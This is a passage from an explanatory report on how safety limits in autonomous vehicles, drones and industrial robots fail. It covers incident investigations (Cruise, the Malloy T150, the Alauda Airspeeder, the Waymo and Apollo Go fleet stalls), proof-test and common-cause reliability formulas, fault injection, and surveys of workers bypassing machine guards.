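Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The collision detector registered an impact, and the car responded as it was programmed to for a side impact. The dragging stopped only when a check on the wheels detected that one was turning differently from the others because of the woman's legs. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

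The reports differ in emphasis on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concludes that it may not have been able to, but also calculates that braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have prevented contact. Koopman stresses this point. The reports do not disagree in this way about the car's second movement. Exponent states that an alert human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

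Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it, and that a brief wait for remote help is justified. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second. He suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have led Cruise to favour pulling over quickly. Waiting in the lane would have blocked traffic for longer after minor collisions, but a few seconds' delay matters little when the car may have hit a person.

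In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the updated car "would have remained stationary". By then, California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. Nobody pointed it out in those first meetings. Cruise relied on a video to show it, and poor internet connections may have kept officials from seeing the whole recording. Cruise has since ceased operations.

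### The drone that took control from its pilot

A response can also go wrong because a person nearby doesn't understand it. On 27 June 2023, a pilot was practising with a Malloy T150, an eight-motor cargo drone, over farmland at South Scarle, near Lincoln in England (AAIB, *Malloy Aeronautics T150*, 2024).

The pilot was flying in a manual mode where the throttle stick directly controlled the drone's lift. A colleague at a ground station saw the drone nearing its geofence's 40-metre ceiling and warned the pilot, who did not immediately understand the wording. When the drone crossed the ceiling, it automatically switched to a mode that returns it to its launch point. The pilot's sticks have no effect in this mode, which begins with a 2-metre climb.

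The pilot had already begun to reduce the throttle and instinctively pulled it back to 2.6 percent to counter the climb. This had no effect while the automatic mode was on. After the colleague reported the mode change, the pilot switched back to manual control. The throttle setting then took effect, and the motors lost almost all their power.

The drone dropped and rolled, and the pilot pushed the throttle to full in less than a second. The drone weighed 55 kilograms that day and its motors could lift 240, so full throttle produced over four times the thrust it needed to hover, and it tipped violently out of control. It headed towards the pilot, who cut the power. The drone hit the ground about 50 metres away, 12 seconds after crossing the ceiling, and nobody was hurt.

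The geofence had worked as configured, detecting the breach and starting the programmed return, but the drone was in no danger where it was. The operator's permit allowed flights up to 120 metres, but the crew had used a standard 40-metre ceiling without discussing whether it suited the flight. The fence also extended too far horizontally. It enclosed a railway line, although the operator's rules banned flights within 25 metres of the track.

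The ground station could also have warned the crew by sounding an alert when the flight mode changed, which the pilot could have heard over the radio, but somebody had turned the alerts off. Pilots at this operator routinely cancelled the automatic return to save time. In its safety documents, the operator relied on the geofence to reduce six risks but included no procedure for what to do after a breach.

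An automatic response can change what the controls do just when a person is most likely to use them. In manual flight, pulling back the throttle is a sensible reaction to an unexpected climb, but here it did nothing at first and then caused a fall once the pilot regained control. A surprised pilot has little time to work this out, because a drone that loses all its lift at 40 metres reaches the ground in under three seconds.

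Training can make a drone's response at its limit less surprising. CHIRP's *Loss of control following geofence breach*, a commentary from a British aviation safety reporting programme, recommends that training cover exactly what a drone will do near the edge of its geofence. According to AAIB's *UAS Malloy Aeronautics T150 Safety Recommendation Document* (2025), the regulator accepted a recommendation to check that operators define such safety features and have procedures for them, and planned to make this clear in its guidance for operations manuals.

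Operators and designers can also make the override safer. The T150's operator stopped using the manual mode and now trains pilots to cancel an automatic return by switching to a mode that holds the drone in place, whatever the throttle setting. A flight controller could enforce the same precaution by withholding manual control until the throttle stick is close to its hover setting.

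## How a broken limit stays hidden and how tests find it

A broken limit can stay hidden for months because many limits go that long without stopping anything. A delivery robot's usual route, for example, may never pass the staircase it has to avoid. When the drone at South Scarle crossed its geofence, by contrast, the crew at least learned that the geofence worked.

| Hidden fault | Why nobody notices |
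|---|---|
| Welded relay contact | The contacts that should cut motor power have fused together. Production needs the motors on, so nothing changes until somebody needs a stop. |
| Misaligned scanner | A forklift has turned the scanner 5 degrees sideways. Four metres away, the edge of its field has moved by about 35 centimetres, leaving a strip of floor uncovered. |
| Frozen sensor value | A distance sensor keeps repeating its last reading, which happened to be "clear". |
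| Stale map | The robot missed the update that added a keep-out zone, so it follows a route that its old map allows. |
| Expired data feed | A weather service has stopped sending data, and the software still uses last night's dry reading. |

Frozen or late sensor data can look normal. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults for testing vehicle software, includes one fault that makes a laser scanner repeat its last good frame and another that makes it deliver frames late. Each frame is a real scan of the road, so software that checks one frame at a time can't detect either fault.

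### The chance that a protection is dead when needed

Engineers write the rate of dangerous undetected failures as *λ*<sub>DU</sub>. It depends on the rate of all dangerous failures, *λ*<sub>D</sub>, and on the diagnostic coverage, *DC*, which is the share of them that automatic self-checks detect:

*λ*<sub>DU</sub> = *λ*<sub>D</sub> × (1 − *DC*)

An undetected failure lasts until a proof test finds it or somebody needs the protection. Just after a successful test, the chance that the protection is dead is close to zero. It then rises steadily, reaching about *λ*<sub>DU</sub> × *τ* at the end of the test interval *τ*. For a single channel, meaning one sensor, controller and switch with no backup, the average is half of that:

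average chance of being dead when needed ≈ *λ*<sub>DU</sub> × *τ* ÷ 2

Suppose a channel has 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and its self-checks detect half of them, so *λ*<sub>DU</sub> is 1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. With a test every 8,760 hours (one year), the average chance is 4.4 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 230. The next table shows how this changes with better self-checks or a different test interval.

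| Time between proof tests | 50% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One year | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20 years (no tests) | 8.8 × 10⁻² | 1.8 × 10⁻² |

The last row applies to equipment that nobody ever tests. An engineer at Analog Devices explains that the interval is then the equipment's whole service life, for example 20 years.

*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of university lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, points out that the result is also the average share of time the protection is not working. In the yearly example with 50 percent coverage, that share is about 38 hours a year. This is an average across all channels. About 1 channel in 114 fails during the year and then stays failed for six months on average.

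A factory can't learn much from its own clean test record. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with 2 × 10⁻⁶ undetected failures per hour would pass an average of about 56 yearly tests before failing one. A site with 25 such components would find a failure about once every two years.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that a proof test finds every hidden fault. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls this assumption "overly optimistic for many applications". *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, shows the effect of missed faults on a shutdown valve that the plant can fully test only every four years. With that test alone, the average chance that the valve won't work when needed is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months lowers it to 0.015, but even hourly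 partial tests could not bring it below 0.014, because they always miss some of the faults.

In a robot cell, pressing the emergency stop every week tests the button, the wiring and the relay, but not the scanner. A fuller test would also include opening each gate and placing a test object at several points along the edge of the scanner's field. If a gate switch has two contacts, the arm may still stop when one has failed, so the tester has to check each contact's signal as well as whether the arm stops.

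*Safety*, an article on the trade site Automation.com, describes a version of the formula that includes the faults a test misses. If *c* is the share of hidden faults that the test can find and *L* is the equipment's service life, the average becomes:

*c* × *λ*<sub>DU</sub> × *τ* ÷ 2 + (1 − *c*) × *λ*<sub>DU</sub> × *L* ÷ 2

If the earlier channel has 50 percent diagnostic coverage and a 20-year life, and yearly tests find 80 percent of its hidden faults, its result rises almost fivefold, from 0.0044 to 0.021. Most of the 0.021 comes from the 20 percent of hidden faults that no test finds.

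The formula also applies only to protections that are rarely needed. HSE sets the limits at one demand a year and two per proof-test interval. A gate that workers open 20 times a day far exceeds both limits. If its switch failed, the fault would not stay hidden for six months, because the next person to walk in would discover it, possibly when the robot hit them.

Machine standards therefore use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. At 1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the gate switch has about a 1 in 114 chance of failing undetected during a year. A 2026 ISO technical report provides formulas for this rate in systems with one or two channels. Like the simpler formula, they assume a constant failure rate, so they suit parts that fail at random better than parts that wear out, such as brakes or relay contacts.

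Software is the biggest exception, because it doesn't wear out. A programming error is in every copy from the day of release and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. It has no meaningful failure rate per hour, and a yearly test that never recreates those conditions will never find it. *Proof Testing … the Challenges* (Bell and Main, 2012) accordingly discusses proof testing as a way to find random hardware failures.

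A calculation based only on hardware failure rates leaves out software errors, so finding them takes different tests. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes testing a search-and-rescue drone system with fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzing found eight faults in how the drones switched between flight modes, some of which could make a drone fly away or get stuck in the air. The developers had found only one of the eight, a missing emergency landing response, despite automated tests, extensive simulation and frequent field trials.

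### What self-checks find and what they miss

A self-check shortens the life of a hidden fault from months to seconds, but each kind of check works only on certain faults.

| Self-check | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Paired channels | Two sensors or processors do the same job, and the robot stops if they disagree. | An error that both share, or a stuck door contact while the door stays shut |
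| Test pulses | The controller switches a live safety signal off for a moment, often less than a millisecond, and checks that the voltage drops. | A welded relay contact, because the pulse is too short to move the relay |
| Watchdog timer | A separate timer stops the robot unless the program resets it on time. | A program that runs on time but calculates the wrong result |
| Heartbeat messages | One device sends regular messages, and the other stops the robot if they cease. | A working sender that transmits old data |
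| Checksum | The controller computes a short code from the safety settings and compares it with the approved one. | Settings that were wrong from the start, or an undamaged map that is out of date |

Some safety relays detect welded contacts with a second contact on the same mechanical linkage. If the main contact welds shut, the second one can't close, and the controller doesn't let the robot restart. But the controller can make this check only after it has signaled the relay to open, so if a cell runs for a month without a stop, the relay goes unchecked for that month.

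To catch frozen data, software has to check the content of messages as well as their timing. PX4's *System Failure Injection*, a guide to deliberately causing faults in the open-source drone autopilot, describes a simulated fault in which a camera-based position system keeps sending its last good value with fresh timestamps. A heartbeat check would miss this fault. Software could flag a long run of identical readings, since real measurements usually vary slightly, or check whether the position changes when the motors are moving the drone. The second check is harder to use on a stationary robot because its real position doesn't change either.

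The dead weather feed has a simpler remedy. Each reading can carry an expiry time, after which the software treats the value as missing.

Diagnostic coverage helps determine a system's performance level under ISO 13849-1, the machine control standard described in the first section. The standard treats coverage below 60 percent as none, so the 50 percent in the example would not count. Level d requires fewer than 1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and level e requires fewer than 1 × 10⁻⁷.

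IEC 61508 instead uses four safety integrity levels (SILs). For protections in frequent use, SIL 2 covers the same range of failure rates as level d, and SIL 3 the same range as level e. For protections that are rarely needed, the SIL depends on the average chance that the protection isn't working. The example's 4.4 × 10⁻³ is in the SIL 2 range, and raising the coverage to 90 percent moves it into the SIL 3 range. To qualify for a rating under either standard, a system must also meet requirements for its structure and for how engineers develop and test its software.

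### Safeguards that people bypass

These calculations don't account for a worker who disables the protection. Many gate switches are triggered by a matching metal or coded piece on the door. If someone fixes a spare piece to the switch, the controller reads the gate as shut even when it is open, and the wiring still passes every test pulse.

*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), the best-known study of how often this happens, reports on 940 questionnaires from safety specialists in a German survey. They estimated that workers had permanently disabled 14 percent of protective devices in metalworking companies and temporarily disabled another 23 percent. Inspectors also examined 202 actual cases. Old equipment doesn't explain the problem, since most of the machines were recent and had the CE mark, with which a manufacturer declares that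 a product meets European rules, according to DGUV.

A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), collected estimates between 2020 and 2022 from 839 people, most of them safety specialists. On average, they estimated that workers had bypassed safeguards on 27.2 percent of machines, including 10 percent where the bypass was permanent. In wood and metal companies, the estimated total was 39.6 percent.

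These figures don't show whether bypassing has become less common. The 2006 study counted protective devices in metalworking, while the newer one counted machines in many industries. Most respondents to the newer survey believed that bypassing had declined over ten years, but its estimate for wood and metal companies is no lower than the old figure of 37 percent. Both surveys rely on opinions instead of inspections of a random sample, and neither gives a separate figure for robots.

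Even so, the estimates are far larger than the failure rates in the earlier calculations. If 10 percent of gate switches were permanently bypassed, the chance that a given switch was ineffective would be more than 20 times the 4.4 × 10⁻³ calculated for random faults. Finding out why workers bypass the gate might then reduce the risk more than spending on better self-checks.

Workers bypass guards mostly for practical reasons. In the newer survey, 63.3 percent of respondents named troubleshooting as a task that commonly leads to bypassing, and just over half named setup and repair. Workers doing these jobs often need to watch the moving machine up close. If it has no suitable mode for that, the guard prevents them from doing the job. Lüken and colleagues found machines on which some tasks were impossible without a bypass. Operators also rated the danger of a bypassed machine much lower than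 inspectors did.

Robot programming creates the same incentive. In *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah (2020) had safety staff at four companies assess their machines against a list of 72 reasons for bypassing. At one company, staff rated bypassing as highly probable when teaching a robot inside its cell, where opening the enclosure triggers an emergency stop. Their reasons included time pressure, convenience and the ease of disabling the safeguard. The rating covers only one robot cell, but the task is common.

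DGUV warns that a worker who temporarily disables a safeguard for a rare task may never restore it. The next person to enter the cell may not know the safeguard is disabled, and so would have no reason to take extra care.

Managers often know about bypasses. Half the respondents in the newer survey knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of one. Where managers tolerated bypassing, 36.8 percent of respondents reported a resulting accident, compared with 17.9 percent elsewhere. Tolerance may not explain the whole difference, since companies with awkward machines might have both more bypassing and more accidents. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French occupational safety body, puts injuries from bypassing in Germany at about 10,000 a year for all kinds of machines.

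A safe manual mode removes much of the motive for bypassing a gate switch, and a switch that works only with its own coded actuator is harder to bypass. Software can also look for signs of a bypass. If a cell's log shows 30 jams cleared inside the fence in a week but no gate openings, the switch is probably bypassed or broken.

### Causing faults on purpose

A proof test checks whether a protection works today. To check whether the robot would detect that the protection had failed, testers use fault injection. They deliberately cause a fault, for example by unplugging a scanner or freezing a sensor reading, and check that the alarm sounds and the robot stops.

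The PX4 autopilot has a built-in tool for deliberately causing faults, which is off by default. It can cut off a sensor's readings, freeze them at one value, add noise or make them drift. It can also stop a motor, either with a report to the autopilot, which then adjusts the other motors, or without one, as can happen with motor controllers that send no feedback.

The test itself can fail silently. PX4 may accept a command for a fault that the simulator can't produce, so the drone keeps flying normally and seems to have passed. PX4's "wrong" setting for GPS changes the reported signal quality but not the position, so it can't show whether a geofence would work with a false position like the one at Durham.

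Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, injected faults into simulated robot arms and guarded against the first problem by checking that each fault had taken effect. They obtained valid evidence for 63 of the 74 planned combinations of task, control software and fault. In 82 runs, the arm completed its task but broke a safety rule, for example by letting go of an object before the receiving arm was ready. A factory that measured only finished tasks would have counted those runs as successes.

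In *A Comprehensive Study on Drones Resilience in the Presence of Inertial Measurement Unit Faults*, Khan, Ivaki and Madeira (2024) tested whether an automatic response comes in time. They ran 840 simulated PX4 flights with faults in the accelerometer, the gyroscope (which measures rotation) or both. The faults included frozen, zero and random values and lasted from 2 to 30 seconds. A flight counted as a failure if the drone crashed or its failsafe, the automatic emergency response, ended the mission.

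| Length of fault | Flights that failed | Share of failures that were crashes | Share in which the failsafe activated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 80% | 73% | 27% |
| 5 seconds | 85% | 73% | 27% |
| 10 seconds | 89% | 70% | 30% |
| 30 seconds | 90% | 34% | 66% |

The failsafe needed at least 1.9 seconds to activate, so a 2-second fault could make a drone unstable before the failsafe responded. The autopilot normally tries a backup sensor first, but the researchers assumed that the fault affected all the sensors, so the results describe a severe case. The drones were also simulated, and real ones may behave differently. The results still show that a failsafe can be switched on and free of faults but respond too slowly.

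*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a better result for a monitor of a simulated car's recognition software. In 100 difficult scenes, the software failed 31 times without an internal warning, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In the other two, the software classified a pedestrian as a different object, such as a statue, and the monitor had no rule for that error. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes, but 100 scenes are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 or 2 percent.

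Fault injection can miss faults its designers didn't think of. In *RoboFACTS*, Lorite-Mora (2026) injected faults into real robots and simulated teams of up to 20 to test a system that checks whether robot experiments run as planned. The checks rejected every attempt with a fault they covered, but faults they didn't cover went unnoticed and changed the results. The system therefore requires researchers to name a check for each condition set by hand, such as the room's lighting, or explain why there is none. An operator could keep a similar list of a robot's limits, with the date someone last made each one stop the robot.

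## Why several limits fail together

Testing each limit separately shows whether it works, but not whether one event could disable several at once. Engineers call that a common cause failure. Suppose a scanner and a gate switch are each not working on one day in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both are out on one day in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100). But if a tenth of each device's failures come from an input card that serves both, the card alone disables both on one day in 1,000.

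### The beta-factor model

Engineers usually correct for this with the beta factor, *β*, which is the share of a channel's dangerous undetected failures that also disable the other channel. For two channels, either of which can stop the robot, with the failure rate *λ*<sub>DU</sub> and test interval *τ* from the previous section:

average chance that both are dead ≈ ((1 − *β*) × *λ*<sub>DU</sub> × *τ*)² ÷ 3 + *β* × *λ*<sub>DU</sub> × *τ* ÷ 2

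The first term covers separate faults that happen to overlap. At time *t* after a test, the chance that one channel is dead is about *λ*<sub>DU</sub>*t*, so the chance that both are dead is about (*λ*<sub>DU</sub>*t*)². The average of *t*² over the test interval *τ* is *τ*² ÷ 3. Multiplying the two channels' average chances would give a divisor of 4, which underestimates the risk even without shared faults, because each channel's chance of being dead peaks at the same moment, just before the next test. The second term covers shared faults. It has the same form as the single-channel result because a second channel gives no protection against them.

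With 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, a test every 8,760 hours and a *β* of 5 percent, the first term is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ and the second is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. The total is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ for independent channels. A single channel would be out of action 4.4 × 10⁻³ of the time, so adding a second channel reduces that fraction about 18-fold, compared with 171-fold if the two were independent.

| *β* | Average chance that both channels are dead | Improvement on one channel |
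|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 171-fold |
| 1% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 64-fold |
| 2% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 39-fold |
| 5% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 18-fold |
| 10% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 10-fold |
| 20% | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 5-fold |

With *β* at 5 percent, adding a third channel with the same shared weakness would lower the result only from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. Reducing *β* from 5 to 2 percent helps about as much as using parts that fail half as often.

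### Where the values of beta come from

Most designers take *β* from a checklist. Under IEC 61508, they earn points for measures such as separate cables, different technologies and protection against heat and interference, then convert the score into a value, usually between 0.5 and 10 percent. ISO 13849-1 has a simpler list with a maximum of 100 points, and designers who score at least 65 may assume a *β* of 2 percent.

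Experts chose the points largely by judgement, and a factory can hardly check the resulting *β* against its own records because shared failures are so rare. If *β* were 5 percent, the site in the previous section, with 25 components and one failure every two years, would have a shared failure about once in 40 years. Pooled records from several sites are more useful. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF reviewed maintenance records from six oil and gas facilities in 2015 and found that shared failures were generally more common than the usual values of *β* implied. Those facilities use valves and gas detectors, so the figures don't transfer directly to robots, but they suggest that a checklist can produce too low a value for *β*.

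These values have even less support for software, because the checklists deal with random hardware failures. If both channels run the same program, an error in it affects both whenever they receive the same input. For that error, *β* is 100 percent, even if the two computers are far apart.

### Programs written separately can fail together

One possible answer is to have separate teams write the program for each channel. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two US universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of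 a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 130 inputs.

The published counts also allow a comparison with the beta factor. An average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and an average pair failed together on about 13. Adding a second program therefore removed about 98 percent of the failures, and the remaining share, just under 2 percent, looks like an ordinary value of *β*. The pair still failed together some 36 times as often as multiplying the two programs' failure rates would predict. The 2 percent figure is an average over 351 pairs, though, and 141 of those never failed together because at least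 one of the two programs never failed. A designer with a single pair doesn't know in advance whether it is better or worse than the average.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why this can happen even if the teams never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers tend to go wrong on the hard ones. If *θ* is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, then across all inputs:

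chance that two programs fail together = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on no others. A single program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Multiplying the failure rates of two programs suggests that both will fail on 1 input in a million, but the true figure is 1 in 10,000. The two figures agree only if every input is equally hard.

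Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of this kind of programming, and other critics objected that the students' development process was not rigorous enough. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had claimed only that designers can't assume independence. They also calculated that a majority vote among three of their programs failed about 19 times less often than a single program. Les Hatton argued in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997) that developers would struggle to improve a single program that much with the same effort. So diverse software can be worth having, but designers can't predict its benefit by multiplying two failure rates.

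Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller added in 1989 that the benefit could be larger if teams have to use different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for the other, so in principle the programs could fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

Learned models may also fail together, because they often share training data as well as a task. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that image-recognition networks of different designs largely made errors on the same pictures. Changing only the network's design may therefore add little protection. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2022) found in *No One Representation to Rule Them All* that models' errors overlapped less when their training methods and data differed more.

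Having each monitor check something different may help further. The three monitors in the runway test described earlier did this, and together they caught 48 percent of the model's errors, close to the about 51 percent expected if their catches had been independent. This near-independence applied only to ordinary pictures.

### What robots' limits have in common

A robot may have a dozen limits in its settings menu that all depend on the same few components.

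| Shared item | How it can fail | Limits that can fail with it |
|---|---|---|
| Position estimate | It drifts, or false satellite signals shift it. | Geofences, keep-out zones, map-based speed limits and the automatic return to the launch point |
| Map | An update is missing, or a lane edge is in the wrong place. | Keep-out zones, approved roads and the rule for where to pull over |
| Clock | It runs slow or jumps. | Limits by time of day, expiry times for weather data and checks that combine several sensors |
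| Power supply | The voltage drops. | Scanners, remote stops and any braking that uses the motors |
| Radio link | Interference or distance blocks it. | Remote stops, remote help, closure updates and live weather limits |
| Settings file | It has the wrong tool length or belongs to another cell. | Space, speed and force limits |
| Learned perception model | It misses a kind of object. | Distance from people, closed lanes, flooded roads and the choice of a safe place to stop |
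| Software version | Every vehicle has the same defect. | Any limit in that software, across the whole fleet |

The false position estimate in the drone swarm accident at Durham is an example of the first row.

A clock fault is easy to overlook because the limits don't seem to depend on time. If a robot's clock stops, last night's weather reading never expires, and a zone that should close at eight in the morning stays open. Smaller timing errors also matter. Suppose a warehouse robot is turning at 90 degrees per second and its software matches each laser scan with a heading from a tenth of a second earlier. The heading is off by 9 degrees, so a person 3 metres away appears almost half a metre to one side. Every check that uses the combined data has the same error.

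A power failure is often safe, since many protective devices stop the robot when their signal disappears. It is dangerous when a protection needs power to act. If a drone's parachute release runs from the main battery, a dead battery stops the motors and also keeps the parachute from opening. A separate battery can still release the parachute, but only if someone keeps it charged.

Adding vehicles that run the same software version adds no protection, because each new one has the same defect. In the construction-zone recall, for example, Waymo estimated that every recalled car had the fault.

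### The drone that ignored its kill switch

On 4 July 2019, the Australian company Alauda Racing flew a 95-kilogram drone, an Airspeeder Mk II, in front of about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) reports that the drone levelled off without a command just over a minute after take-off. The pilot told a colleague to operate the kill switch, which should have stopped the motors, but it had no effect.

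The drone climbed for more than four minutes to about 8,000 feet (2,400 metres), into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. Then its battery ran down, and it fell into a wheat field 40 metres from occupied houses and about 700 metres outside its permitted area. Nobody was hurt. The wind was light, but a stronger one could have carried the drone over the city of Chichester.

The kill switch looked independent of the flight controls because it had its own battery, circuit board and radio frequency. To use it, the colleague typed a command on a laptop, whose transmitter hung from a cable. The signal was meant to open a relay on the drone, cutting power to the flight controller and stopping the motors.

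But both circuit boards were in one box, where the same vibration or impact could damage them. The company had moved that box, without inspecting the boards, from a second drone that had lost power and landed hard the day before. Both systems also depended on radio reception and on the same relay. The designers had wired the relay to stay closed if the kill switch lost power. The drone would then keep flying normally, and because the radio link was one-way, the crew could not notice the fault in flight.

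The flight controller's response to a lost signal made things worse. It levelled the drone and held the last throttle setting to give the pilot time to regain control. The drone had been climbing into a turn when it lost the signal, so it kept climbing.

Investigators also compared the operator's safety case, the document on which the approval rested, with what they found.

| Protection on paper | What investigators found |
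|---|---|
| Control radio with a long range | The transmitter was set to 10 milliwatts, a hundredth of the power used on earlier flights, and to a frequency not permitted for airborne use. |
| Survey of radio signals at the site | The operator had surveyed the control signal but not the kill switch's signal. |
| Kill switch for every spotter | There was one, beside the pilot. |
| Spare control transmitter | It was in the workshop. |
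| Height and battery readings for the pilot | The equipment was not on the drone. |
| Speed limit of 11 metres per second | The drone reached about 25, and the pilot had no speed display. |
| Buffer zone 45 metres wide | The drone flew inside it at times. The plan used an old image that showed the runway 15 metres too wide. |

Even these protections, which existed only on paper, depended on each other, because breaking the speed limit also made the buffer too narrow. A drone that lost power at 11 metres per second and a height of 20 metres would land about 22 metres farther on, well inside the buffer. At 25 metres per second, it would travel 50 metres and cross the whole buffer, even if somebody cut the power instantly.

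The AAIB could not establish exactly why the drone lost its control signal, but it thought the likely cause was radio interference or a failure of the onboard control system. It also could not determine why the kill switch had no effect. In the wreckage, the relay and a power lead had come off the kill switch's board. Either fault would have disabled the switch, but the impact may have caused both. After investigators and the operator reattached the parts, the switch worked every time.

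The drone had no flight recorder, so it is unknown whether one event disabled both systems or the kill switch had already failed when the crew needed it. The crew had tested the switch on the ground before take-off, but it could have failed unnoticed any time afterwards. The accident shows how much the two systems shared, but doesn't prove that a shared fault disabled them.

### How the drone got its approval

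Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had approved the flights the day before. Its staff had noticed the main weakness, writing to the operator on 26 June that critical recovery and backup systems seemed to be missing. The CAA responded by limiting the drone's height, speed and flight area, assuming that the kill switch could bring it down inside that area. The flight area therefore protected the public only if the switch worked, so the flight limits and the kill switch were not separate layers of protection.

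The safety case rated a radio failure as "improbable" and listed the kill switch among the remedies, but didn't cover what would happen if both failed. It also claimed that the drone had passed an airworthiness assessment by Australia's aviation regulator, but the regulator told investigators that it had made no specific assessment of the aircraft. The CAA had contacted the Australian regulator, which said it needed the operator's permission to release information. The CAA then relied on what the operator had supplied.

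CAA staff neither met the operator nor inspected the drone before approving the flights. Two of them came to Goodwood on the day and asked to observe the preparations, but the operator declined because its crew had already started their checks. An inspection could have revealed the missing equipment and the poor workmanship. A specialist later found that the circuit boards did not meet any of the three classes of an industry standard for electronic assembly.

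The AAIB made 15 recommendations, including that the CAA require radio surveys from operators whose safety systems depend on a radio link, and review those surveys. The CAA replied that the law does not require separate radio reports and that its guidance advises operators to keep records. *RPAS*, the CAA's list of its responses, lists that recommendation as "Not Adequate - Closed". The CAA now plans to examine larger, custom-built drones like this one and observe a test flight, though it considers doing so for every operator impractical.

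### San Francisco: too many calls for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at or in the middle of junctions.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. On the day of the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that staff fell behind, and waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

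This can happen without any fault in a car. For example, a fleet of 300 cars might have remote staff who can answer 20 requests a minute. Normally each car asks for help once every 30 minutes, so the staff receive 10 requests a minute. In a blackout, each car asks after every 6 minutes of driving. The staff can still answer only 20 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 15 minutes on average and spends 9 of those minutes waiting. At any moment, about 180 cars are stopped.

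Phone networks also failed during the blackout, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have lost contact with the staff altogether. Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections. Its testimony at a city hearing in March 2026 fits that explanation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars managed well at first, but requests overloaded the system as the blackout continued into the evening. The size of the problem is harder to judge because Waymo told California's utilities commission of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles but didn't say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

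Emergency crews rely mainly on Waymo's hotline for first responders to get a stalled car moved. Waymo attributed slow answers on that line to the same surge in requests, according to SFCTA, the county transport authority. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the operator handles each car separately.

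Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked in smaller outages. It can now send the whole fleet a message about a regional blackout, so that cars at dark signals don't have to request confirmation, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes much of the queue, but the cars now all depend on that message, which has to reach them while phone networks may be failing. A mistaken message could also make many cars less cautious at once.

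### Wuhan: a hundred cars stop at once

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected (Reuters, 2026). Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

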